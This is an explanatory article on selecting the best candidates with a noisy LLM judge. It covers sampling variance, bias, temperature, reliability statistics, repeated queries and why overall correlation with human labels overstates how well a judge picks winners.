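# Choosing the best options with a noisy LLM judge: sampling variance, query cost and the budget needed

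## What does it mean to pick the best options with an LLM as the scorer?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a piece of text or pick the better of two. Developers often use such judges just to measure something, such as how good a chatbot is. Selection is a narrower use, in which the judge's scores determine which few of many options go forward. The options, or candidates, may be answers to one question, research ideas, papers, prompts or whole AI systems. Each call to the judge is a query, which returns one score or one verdict and costs a little money.

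Statisticians have studied this task, which they call ranking and selection, since the 1950s, using expensive, noisy measurements to compare crop varieties, medical treatments and simulated systems. In 2023 language models became good enough to supply the measurements. In late March, *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score machine-written text. A day later, *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023), a group of university researchers' announcement of an open chatbot, used GPT-4 to mark chatbots out of ten on 80 questions, an exercise the group called "fun and non-scientific". In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

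One current use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to one question and a judge picks the one the user sees. Generating the candidates has become easy, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out, and the hard part is telling which is best, especially as N grows. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges identified a research agent's one sound run less reliably among four to seven flawed alternatives than when it was paired with just one. Some drop is expected from arithmetic alone. If a judge ranks the sound run above any one rival 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it ranks that run above all of five rivals only 33% of the time.

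Search systems use judges to move the most relevant retrieved passages to the top of the list, where a reader or another model will look. In prompt optimisation, the candidates are different wordings of an instruction. Each wording's score is an average over many test questions, so the cost grows with the number of wordings and the number of questions. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) put the cost of running 153 models through AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, at almost $800.

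LLM judges also rank research ideas and papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an idea generator, built by Si and colleagues, that wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, where each round pairs ideas with similar records so far. *IdeaReward* (2026) uses a simpler baseline judge, with a prompt adapted from the reviewer guidelines of three large machine-learning conferences, and ranks by a single overall score.

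### Two hundred ideas and ten places

Suppose a research group has 200 ideas for its next project, and a senior member with time to read ten of them properly. The group asks an LLM judge to score every idea from 1 to 10 and hands over the ten with the highest scores. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, use round figures of $5 for a human judgment and a cent or less for a judge's. At those rates one pass over the 200 ideas costs $2 instead of $1,000. The group could easily afford to run the judge again, ten or fifty times. Whether it should depends on what is wrong with the scores, and for that it helps to split each score into parts:

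observed score = true quality + systematic bias + random error

or, for the j-th query about idea i, x_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij.

The group wants to know true quality, q, which is the hardest of these to determine. In practice, researchers substitute a reference label, such as an expert's rating or, for a maths problem, the checked answer. For research ideas, even this label is unreliable. Three experts scored a sample of 72 ideas for *InsightPro* (2026), and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Judges look less reliable in other comparisons, such as *Ideation Arena* (2026), where 14 judges matched expert preferences between research proposals 60% to 73% of the time. Experts who read a proposal can also only guess how the research would turn out, so Si and colleagues later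 had 43 researchers each carry out one idea.

Systematic bias, b, is the part of the judge's error that stays the same however often the group repeats the query. For example, a judge may favour long proposals or fashionable topics. Bias harms selection when it differs between candidates. If the judge scores every idea one point too high, the top ten don't change. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged one another's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. Qwen 2.5 7B came last of the five on the panel's average but tied for first when it was its own judge.

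The random error, e, is the part of a score that changes when the same judge gets the identical query twice. Its average is zero by definition, because any nonzero average belongs in b, and its variance is the sampling variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates its standard deviation at about 0.6 points, using two small and now old OpenAI models as judges.

If the group queries the LLM about an idea n times and averages the scores, the variance of the random part falls from σ² to σ²/n, provided the errors are independent. Four queries halve the standard deviation, and a hundred reduce it to a tenth. However, the average converges to q + b, and more queries do not remove b.

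Suppose two ideas near the cut, A and B, have true qualities of 6.6 and 6.0. The judge scores A without bias but adds a point to B because its proposal is long and polished. If the random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, one query each ranks A above B 32% of the time. Averaging 25 queries each reduces that to less than 1%, so the 48 extra queries make the wrong order almost certain. Without the bias, they would have raised the chance of the right order from 76% to more than 99.9%.

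A judge that gives steady scores may still be a poor one. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread between three judges scoring the same output was two to four times the spread within one judge over ten runs. Rerunning a single judge would have shown only the smaller spread. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that sampling more tasks reduces the variance but not the judge's bias. Adding other judges reduces the part of the bias on which they differ, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a bias shared by the whole panel remains in its average.

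Much of the theory leaves out the judge's bias, b. Saha and colleagues, for instance, write the observed score as the true score plus noise with a mean of zero. The mathematics is sound, but when the judge is biased, this "true score" is the candidate's mean score, q + b, which is the judge's long-run average for that candidate.

### When is a selection right?

Top-m selection, which many papers call top-k, means returning the m best candidates, here 10 out of 200. The order within the ten does not matter, nor does the order among the other 190. Zhou and colleagues call it a waste of resources to work out which method ranks 84th out of 100 when the user wants only the winner. Selection costs less than a full ranking because it skips this work.

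The line between tenth and eleventh place does matter. An idea's gap is its distance from that line. *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan, 2012) defines the gap for an idea inside the top ten as its mean score minus that of the eleventh idea, and for an idea outside as the mean score of the tenth idea minus its own. One or two queries are usually enough to tell whether an idea with a gap of three points belongs in the top ten, but an idea with a gap of 0.05 needs far more.

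The strictest measure of success is the probability of correct selection, the chance that the ten returned ideas are exactly the ten best. A random draw of ten ideas from 200 would succeed about once in 22 quadrillion tries. Recall gives partial credit, since it is the share of the true top ten that the selection returns. A random draw averages 5% recall. The two measures can differ widely for the same judge. If each of the ten best ideas had a 95% chance of making the list, independently of the others, recall would average 95% and the probability of correct selection would be about 60%.

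Quality lost, unlike either of those numbers, depends on how bad the wrongly chosen ideas are. It is the average true quality of the ten best ideas minus the average true quality of the ten returned. Statisticians call it expected opportunity cost or simple regret. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) lists both this measure and a compromise, the probability of good selection, which accepts any choice close enough to the best.

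Suppose four ideas have true qualities of 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 and 4.0, there is one place to fill, and the judge chooses the second. The selection is incorrect and recall is zero, but the loss in quality is only 0.1 points. A random choice would average 7.0, so the judge gains 1.0 of the 1.1 points that a perfect choice would gain over chance, or 91%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) calls this share "recovery". The paper's own example has four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the second of those loses 0.20. A random choice averages about 0.74, so recovery is negative and the user would have done better, on average, by choosing at random.

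For the group with 200 ideas, quality lost is probably the more useful measure, because the tenth and eleventh ideas may be nearly interchangeable. If one idea is far better than the rest and the reader mainly needs to find it, the more useful measure is the chance that the ten include it. Picking ten ideas instead of one then serves only to raise that chance.

"Best" also has more than one meaning in this research. Much of the theory comes from work on multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines, where each candidate is an arm and each query is a pull that returns a random score. There, the best candidates are those with the highest mean scores, so a guarantee of correct selection applies to q + b. Landesberg uses "correct selection" for how often the candidate the judge scores highest is also the one the reference labels rank highest. A procedure can have a 99% chance of finding the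 ten candidates with the highest mean judge scores and a much smaller chance of finding the ten that experts would choose.

### Scores or comparisons, and when to stop

The group has been asking for pointwise scores, which rate each idea on its own. It could instead ask for pairwise comparisons, in which the judge picks the better of two ideas. Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while separate scores can miss fine differences and may shift when the judge model changes. For 200 ideas, one pointwise pass takes 200 queries and one pass over every pair takes 19,900. Some methods avoid comparing every pair. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, runs a small first round to find a few strong candidates and uses the remaining comparisons on those.

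Whole-number scores also produce ties. With 200 ideas and ten possible scores, at least 20 ideas must share a score, and after a single pass tenth and eleventh place will often be tied. Comparisons are also subject to the errors described above. Random error can flip the verdict when the group repeats the query, and systematic bias can favor, for example, whichever idea comes first in the prompt.

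Either way, the group has to decide when to stop. No finite number of queries makes the selection certain (*Review on Ranking and Selection*, 2020), so the group must fix either its spending or its risk of error. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) compares these two versions of the problem. With a fixed budget, the group sets the total in advance, say 2,000 queries or $20, and looks for the way to spend it that minimises the chance of error. With fixed confidence, which the ranking-and-selection literature calls fixed precision, the group sets the error rate, say a 5% chance that the ten contain any wrong idea, and looks for the way to reach it with the fewest queries on average. Both versions need rules for which idea to query next and which ten to return. Fixed confidence also needs a rule for when the evidence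 is strong enough to stop.

Fixed confidence limits the chance of error, but it can require an enormous number of queries when the tenth and eleventh ideas have nearly equal mean scores. If the means are equal, there is no unique top ten to find, and Kaufmann and colleagues assume that this does not happen. An older approach, dating back to Robert Bechhofer's work in 1954, guarantees a correct selection only when the best candidate leads by at least a margin that the user chooses. The research group could decide that differences under 0.2 points are not worth the extra queries. With a fixed budget, the group knows the maximum number of queries in advance but has no guarantee about the error.

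Chick and colleagues think both versions leave out the cost of a mistake, which a manager would want to know. They doubt that the same error rate can be right whether a measurement costs a hundredth of a cent or $100,000. They propose measuring the cost of the queries and the expected cost of an inferior choice in the same unit, then minimising the sum. For the research group, a query costs a cent and a poor choice could waste months of somebody's work, so minimising the sum would mean many repeat queries, until bias makes up most of the remaining error.

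## How much do an LLM judge's scores change when the same question is asked again?

Repeat queries are worth making only if the judge's random error is large compared with the gaps between candidates. Researchers measure that error by sending a judge the same query many times. Some report verdicts close to a coin flip and others report near-perfect consistency, mostly because they had the judge score different items and used different statistics.

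### Fifty repeats of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most repeats. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task, and also gave every answer 50 separate scores. The tasks ranged from coding and maths to ethics and role-play. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict:

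flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict ÷ number of repeats)

The flip rate is the share of a judge's repeated verdicts that differ from its most common one, so a judge that picks answer A 43 times out of 50 and answer B seven times has a flip rate of 14%. The average over both judges was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to it. The mean flip rate was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks (28%). Verdicts hardly ever flipped on knowledge and role-play questions but often did on coding, writing and reasoning questions. The highest flip rate was 56%, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie, and the most common of the three verdicts got only 44% of the votes.

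The paper's task-by-task figures imply that two runs picked at random would disagree at least 18% of the time. The paper's own estimate, that about one comparison in seven would change on a rerun, is too low because it is based on the average flip rate, which compares each run with the majority. Someone who reruns a judge compares two single runs, and either one can differ from the majority.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable. A single run matched the 50-vote verdict 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. The figure of 11 is a poor guide for planning because it averages over easy and hard tasks. Three votes were enough to reach 95% on the easier tasks, but 50 were too few on the harder ones. In a selection, the hard comparisons are those near the cutoff, where a verdict is most needed. The 50-vote verdict is also unreliable when the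 pair is close. If a judge prefers A 52% of the time, 50 votes give A a majority only about 56% of the time.

Two design choices probably raised the flip rate. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which is why the paper describes the test as a stress test. The order of the two answers also changed at random between repeats, so a judge with no randomness that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of 50%. If it did so on 27% of the tasks and chose the same answer regardless of order on the rest, its mean flip rate would be about 13.6%, the same as the measured one. The measured rate therefore mixes sampling noise with position bias. The two are hard to separate because the paper uses the letter A both for GPT-4o-mini's answer and for whichever answer came first.

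In a smaller experiment, the judges repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero, a setting that turns off deliberate randomness. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell to 2.8%, which suggests that most of its flips were sampling noise. This assumes the order of the answers was still changing, in which case any order effect strong enough to reverse a verdict would have remained. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only to 7.9%. All of those flips came from seven tasks, which had an average flip rate of about a third, and one task reached 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the provider's hardware and software, but this was not tested, and a verdict that flips half the time at temperature zero looks more like an order effect.

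### How often two runs disagree on other tasks

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations, asking them to choose the better conversation or declare a tie. The prompt was identical in every run, so changes in answer order cannot explain the results. The most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the pairs, so two of its runs disagreed, on average, on at least about 26% of them.

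*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a similar figure for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts. An unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts but moved the overall score by only about a point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel when a benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts. This averaging helps a developer choose between whole systems, which each have many results, but it doesn't help a group choose between single answers or research ideas, which each have one result per pass.

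*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) shows most clearly how repeated scoring can change which option is selected. A judge scored eight successive attempts at reading each of 39 tables, in three separate runs. Between any two runs, 76% to 81% of the scores matched, and the median difference between an attempt's highest and lowest score was zero. But the set of top-scoring attempts was the same in all three runs for only 41% of the tables. When ties went to the earliest attempt, the winner was the same in all three runs for 64% of the tables. With eight similar candidates, a change in one or two scores is often enough to change which comes first.

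In all of these studies, roughly a fifth to a quarter of individual verdicts or scores changed from one run to the next. The tasks and judges differ too much for a precise common figure, but this range is a reasonable first guess for close candidates.

### The same noise can look large or small

Studies that call their judges stable usually rely on a reliability coefficient. The most common is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items' mean scores:

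ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between repeats)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that repeats never change a score, and 0 means that all the variation is noise. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times against a checklist of 26 yes-or-no criteria. The ICC was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 short texts for signs of harmful intentions on a scale from 0 to 10, three times at temperature zero, and the ICC was 0.977.

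These numbers describe the items as much as the judge, because the variance between items appears in both halves of the fraction. Suppose a judge's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the estimate from *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The coefficient then depends entirely on how far apart the candidates are:

| Standard deviation of the candidates' mean scores | ICC, one query each | ICC, average of four queries |
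|---|---|---|
| 2.0 points | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 point | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 points | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |

For the research group choosing ten of 200 ideas, the first row might describe all 200 and the last row the 20 or so competing for the final places. A judge can easily reject the worst hundred and still order those 20 almost at random, so a coefficient calculated over all 200 isn't evidence that the judge can distinguish between ideas of similar quality.

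Schreiber and Goldstein's figure is high partly for this reason. They chose their 100 texts about equally from low, middle and high scores, which makes sense for a judge that has to tell harmful texts from harmless ones. The judge gave 94 of the texts the same score in every run. The average standard deviation per text was 0.09 points, so the six texts whose scores changed must have had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the texts' mean scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same noise would have produced an ICC of 0.40 at most.

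Haldar and Hockenmaier used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The correction matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If two runs each call 95% of summaries accurate, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha of about −0.05. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good agreement. Alpha varied widely with both the model and the task. On MT-Bench, it was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3. On SummaC, where the judge only decides whether a summary is factually consistent with an article, the same models had alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79.

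Human raters agreed with one another on the MT-Bench conversations at an alpha of only 0.48. This measures agreement between people rather than between repeated runs of a judge, but it suggests that many of the pairs were hard for anyone to tell apart.

The German benchmark *MÖVE* avoids the problem by reporting the noise itself. GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times, and the typical standard deviation for one item was 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5% of the scale. The 0.6 points in *The Coin Flip Judge?* are about 7% of a scale from 1 to 10. These noise levels are similar, even though *MÖVE* reports a judge stable enough to tell strong models from weak ones and *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports verdicts close to a coin flip. *MÖVE* also warns that the uncertainty from rerunning the judge is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

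### Are newer judges steadier?

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released in 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each model scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times on five scales from 1 to 5, at maximum reasoning effort. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96.

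Most of that range came from differences between the scales. For partnership, or how well the counsellor collaborates with the client, all four models had an ICC between 0.90 and 0.95. For "softening sustain talk", or how the counsellor handles a client's arguments against changing, the ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so there was little to distinguish one counsellor from another on this scale. Human experts hardly agreed on it either, with a single-rater ICC of 0.03. Some of the models' scores on this scale were uninformative even though they didn't change between runs. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave all six sessions by one type of counsellor exactly 4 in every run.

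The overall quality score, which is closest to what the research group would ask for, had an ICC between 0.51 and 0.82, so the newer judges with long reasoning are still noisy on at least some tasks. The study is too limited to establish whether they are more consistent than the small models of 2024 and 2025, because it had only 18 sessions and three runs, and the ICC depends on the items being scored.

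A larger study found better repeatability for essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges from four companies score 2,377 student essays at least three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. One or two calls were enough to reach 0.80 on a coefficient similar to the ICC. The essays varied widely in quality, so this result is weak evidence of how well the judges would order the ten best. The scores were also much more consistent than accurate, with correlations with the human scores of only 0.47 to 0.56. Sunkavalli notes that averaging more calls makes a score more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

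### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls this draw. At a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, at lower temperatures it favours the likelier tokens more strongly, and at zero it always takes the most probable one.

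Suppose that the judge replies with only a score, and that its probabilities for idea A are 45% for a 7, 40% for an 8 and 15% for a 9. Repeated queries at a temperature of 1 would return all three scores, with a mean of 7.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. The scores vary even though the idea and the judge stay the same, because each query draws one score at random from these probabilities.

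Most judges write a rationale first, which adds many more random draws. An early choice of "familiar" instead of "elegant" can lead to a different argument and then to a different score. The total variance has two parts:

variance of the score = variance between rationales + average variance within a rationale

When an LLM judge writes a rationale before scoring, the variation in its score has two parts. The first is how much the mean score differs from one rationale to another, and the second is the randomness left in the score after the rationale is written. Asking for a rationale does not necessarily make the scores more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried step-by-step reasoning and worked examples in the prompt, and neither improved agreement between runs.

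Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Usually this doesn't affect the text. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draw.

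The share of the noise that comes from deliberate sampling differs between studies. Sunkavalli, who also had some of the essays scored at temperature zero, attributes most of the variance between repeats at temperature 0.7 to deliberate sampling. By contrast, all of the variation in *MÖVE* arose at temperature zero with a fixed seed, settings at which OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs.

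### Temperature zero fixes one draw

Setting the temperature to zero mainly hides the noise. The group wants the judge's mean score for an idea, but temperature zero returns the most probable score or, if the judge writes a rationale first, the score that follows from one particular rationale.

The mean score and the most probable score can rank ideas differently. Idea A, above, has a mean score of 7.7 and a most probable score of 7. Suppose idea B has a 45% chance of scoring 8, a 40% chance of scoring 7 and a 15% chance of scoring 6. Its mean is 7.3 and its most probable score is 8. The judge scores A higher on average, but at temperature zero it ranks B first every time. Running it 25 times would cost 25 times as much and give the same wrong order. In effect, temperature zero turns most of the random error into systematic bias, which repetition can't reduce.

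Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on the SummaC summaries. They compared a single sampled run, a majority vote over three runs and a run with sampling turned off, and measured how well each matched the human labels. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to the consistent and the inconsistent summaries:

| Judge | One sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
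|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance. But compared with a single sampled run, the loss is only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, about one standard deviation or less. A simpler reading is that a run without sampling is about as good as any other single run. Without sampling, the group mainly loses the improvement from voting, which was 1.2 to 2.5 points here.

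*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least ten repeats at temperature zero and cites its 11-vote result in support. But that result came from runs at temperature 1, where each vote was a new draw. At temperature zero, most of the ten votes would repeat the first, so they would add little beyond any benefit from changing the answer order. Sampling should therefore stay on when votes will be averaged. Temperature zero makes more sense for reproducing an earlier result or debugging software, though even then the output may not be identical.

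### Getting the average from a single query

If the judge replies with a bare score, there is a cheaper way to find the mean. The model has already computed the probability of every possible score, so the software can multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

expected score = sum of (score × probability of that score)

For idea A, the expected score is 7 × 0.45 + 8 × 0.40 + 9 × 0.15 = 7.7, which the average of repeated queries at a temperature of 1 would approach. A single query gives this value without sampling noise. The method also breaks the ties that whole-number scores produce, since two ideas will rarely have the same expected score. The software should first rescale the probabilities of the valid scores to add up to 100%, because the model usually gives a little probability to other tokens. A score of 10 needs care if the model writes it as two tokens.

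Probability weighting loses much of its advantage when the judge writes a rationale before giving a score. The probabilities then apply only to that rationale, so weighting by them removes the variance within a rationale but leaves the variance between rationales. Suppose the total variance is 0.36, of which 0.30 lies between rationales. A probability-weighted score from one query would have a variance of 0.30, while the average of two ordinary queries would have a variance of 0.18. The same problem arises with reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought before they answer, often without showing it to the user. A group could ask an ordinary model to skip the rationale, but it would then have to check that the scores are as accurate without one.

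Many commercial interfaces also return no token probabilities, or only those of the few likeliest tokens. Because of this limit, *G-Eval*, a 2023 method for scoring machine-written text with GPT-4, sampled 20 scores per text at a temperature of 1 and used their frequencies to estimate the probabilities. Weighting scores by these frequencies is the same as averaging the 20 samples, so it gave no saving over repeated sampling.

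Even if weighted scores are steadier, they may not lead to better choices of candidates. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe *G-Eval*'s approach but did not include it in their comparison, so their results do not show whether it would match a majority vote. A group that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines can run a small test with a few dozen candidates, comparing the expected score from one query with the mean of 20 sampled scores and checking both against any human ratings it has.

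### Repeats that turn out to be copies

These measurements all assume that each repeat is a new response, but this assumption can fail without warning. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 judgments from nine judges, asking for each score three times to separate random error from other sources of variance. The queries went through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to the model providers. To save time and money, the gateway stored responses and returned them when a request was repeated, so at first 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies.

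Because the gateway returned copies instead of new responses, the variance between repeats was zero. Anand points out that judges would appear perfectly consistent in any reliability study run through such a gateway. The same fault would spoil a selection. A group that believed it had averaged ten queries per idea would have the result of only one, with all of its noise, and the ten identical scores would make that result look reliable.

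Anand found the copies because the study had logged the identifier attached to every response. Reasoning models also failed silently in the same study, returning empty answers because the output limit was long enough for a score but not for the reasoning before it. A program that skips missing scores would continue with fewer queries than the group had planned, or with one judge missing from its panel.

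Identical scores alone are weak evidence of copying, because a ten-point scale produces many of them by chance. Long rationales that match word for word are much stronger evidence when the temperature is 1. At temperature 0, a consistent judge may generate the same text twice, so only the identifiers distinguish a new response from a stored one.

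## Does a judge that agrees with people overall also pick the right winner?

Steady scores help only if the right candidate scores highest. Developers usually check this by correlating the judge's scores with reference labels for a sample of answers, and they often accept a correlation of about 0.5. Landesberg tested a judge with roughly that correlation and found that its choices were only a little better than random.

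The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the answers, two with identical instructions and one with different instructions, and the larger Llama 405B wrote the fourth. The judge, which the paper lists as OpenAI's GPT-5, gave each answer one score from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47. But it picked the best of the four answers for only 31.6% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

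Recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves, was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). If the four answers to a typical prompt average 70 points for quality and the best has 76, a perfect judge would gain six points over random choice, and this judge would gain about 1.3.

### Agreement about prompts and agreement about answers

The overall correlation mixes two kinds of agreement. To separate them, Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

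score = average score for the prompt + the candidate's deviation from that average

The reference labels split in the same way. Some prompts are easy for every model, and others are hard for every model. A judge that distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones will get the prompt averages roughly right, which raises the overall correlation. But a selection compares answers to the same prompt. These answers share one prompt average, so only the deviations affect which answer wins.

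In this invented example, a judge scores three answers to each of three questions:

| Question | Answer | Reference label | Judge's score | Label's deviation | Score's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 94 | 89 | +4 | +4 |
| Easy | B | 90 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | C | 86 | 81 | −4 | −4 |
| Medium | A | 74 | 70 | +4 | 0 |
| Medium | B | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | C | 66 | 70 | −4 | 0 |
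| Hard | A | 54 | 51 | +4 | −4 |
| Hard | B | 50 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | C | 46 | 59 | −4 | +4 |

The judge picks the best answer to the easy question, ties all three answers to the medium one and picks the worst answer to the hard one. Its choices have an average quality of 70, the same as random choices, so its recovery is zero. Yet the overall correlation between the scores and the labels is 0.96, because the judge can tell easy questions from hard ones. The correlation between the two columns of deviations is zero.

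Landesberg's data had a milder form of the same problem. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The correlation between the deviations, known as the within-prompt correlation, was only 0.27. These figures show how much each kind of agreement contributed to the overall correlation:

overall correlation = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

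The second term is about 0.06, so nearly all of the 0.47 came from agreement about prompt averages. If the judge had kept that agreement but chosen at random within each prompt, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41. If its deviations within each prompt had matched the labels' perfectly, the correlation would have risen only to 0.63.

Easy comparisons also inflate the results, much as a wide spread of items inflates the intraclass correlation. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at telling the four original answers apart. A useful test therefore needs candidates that are as similar to each other as those in the real selection.

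Rescaling the scores can also raise the correlation without improving the choices. Landesberg fitted a rising curve to convert each judge's scores into estimates of the labels. Across five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Such a curve cannot reverse the order of two candidates or separate two that are tied, but it can create new ties where it levels off.

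If all 200 of the research group's ideas answer the same question, the group avoids part of this problem because there are no prompt averages to inflate the correlation. If the ideas cover several topics, topic averages can inflate it too. Hopeless ideas can also inflate it, as the deliberately bad answers did, so the group should check agreement among the ideas that have a real chance of making the top ten.

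### How much within-prompt agreement is enough?

Under simple assumptions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that the true qualities of the candidates follow a normal distribution, and that the judge's score mixes true quality with independent noise:

score = ρ × quality + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

Here quality and noise both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, so a candidate's expected quality is ρ times its score. On average, the best of four candidates has a quality 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of four scores is equally far above the mean score. The candidate with the highest score therefore has an expected quality of ρ × 1.03, which is a fraction ρ of what a perfect choice would achieve. The same reasoning applies to choosing ten ideas from 200.

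Landesberg also estimated that a judge in this benchmark needs a within-prompt correlation of 0.42 for a recovery of 50%, 0.76 for 75% and 0.92 for 90%. These estimates are close to the simple rule. The estimate of 0.17 for a recovery of 25% looks too low, since the judge in the main test had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21.0%.

Five other judges, all now superseded, scored a shared sample of 500 prompts:

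| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The overall correlation also puts the five judges in the right order here, but it overstates how well each one chooses. Landesberg shows that it cannot predict recovery in general, since for any overall correlation between 0 and 1, one can construct data with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

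In practice, one model often writes all the candidates. Landesberg tested this in a pilot where Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini judged them and GPT-5.2's scores served as the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to show that judges fail in this setting. If recovery varies between prompts as much as it did in the main test, the 95% margin of error for 24 prompts is about 32 percentage points, so the result is compatible with the 29% that the simple rule predicts.

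### Ties turn the choice into a lottery

The judge in the main test could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels were equal in 16.1%. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time.

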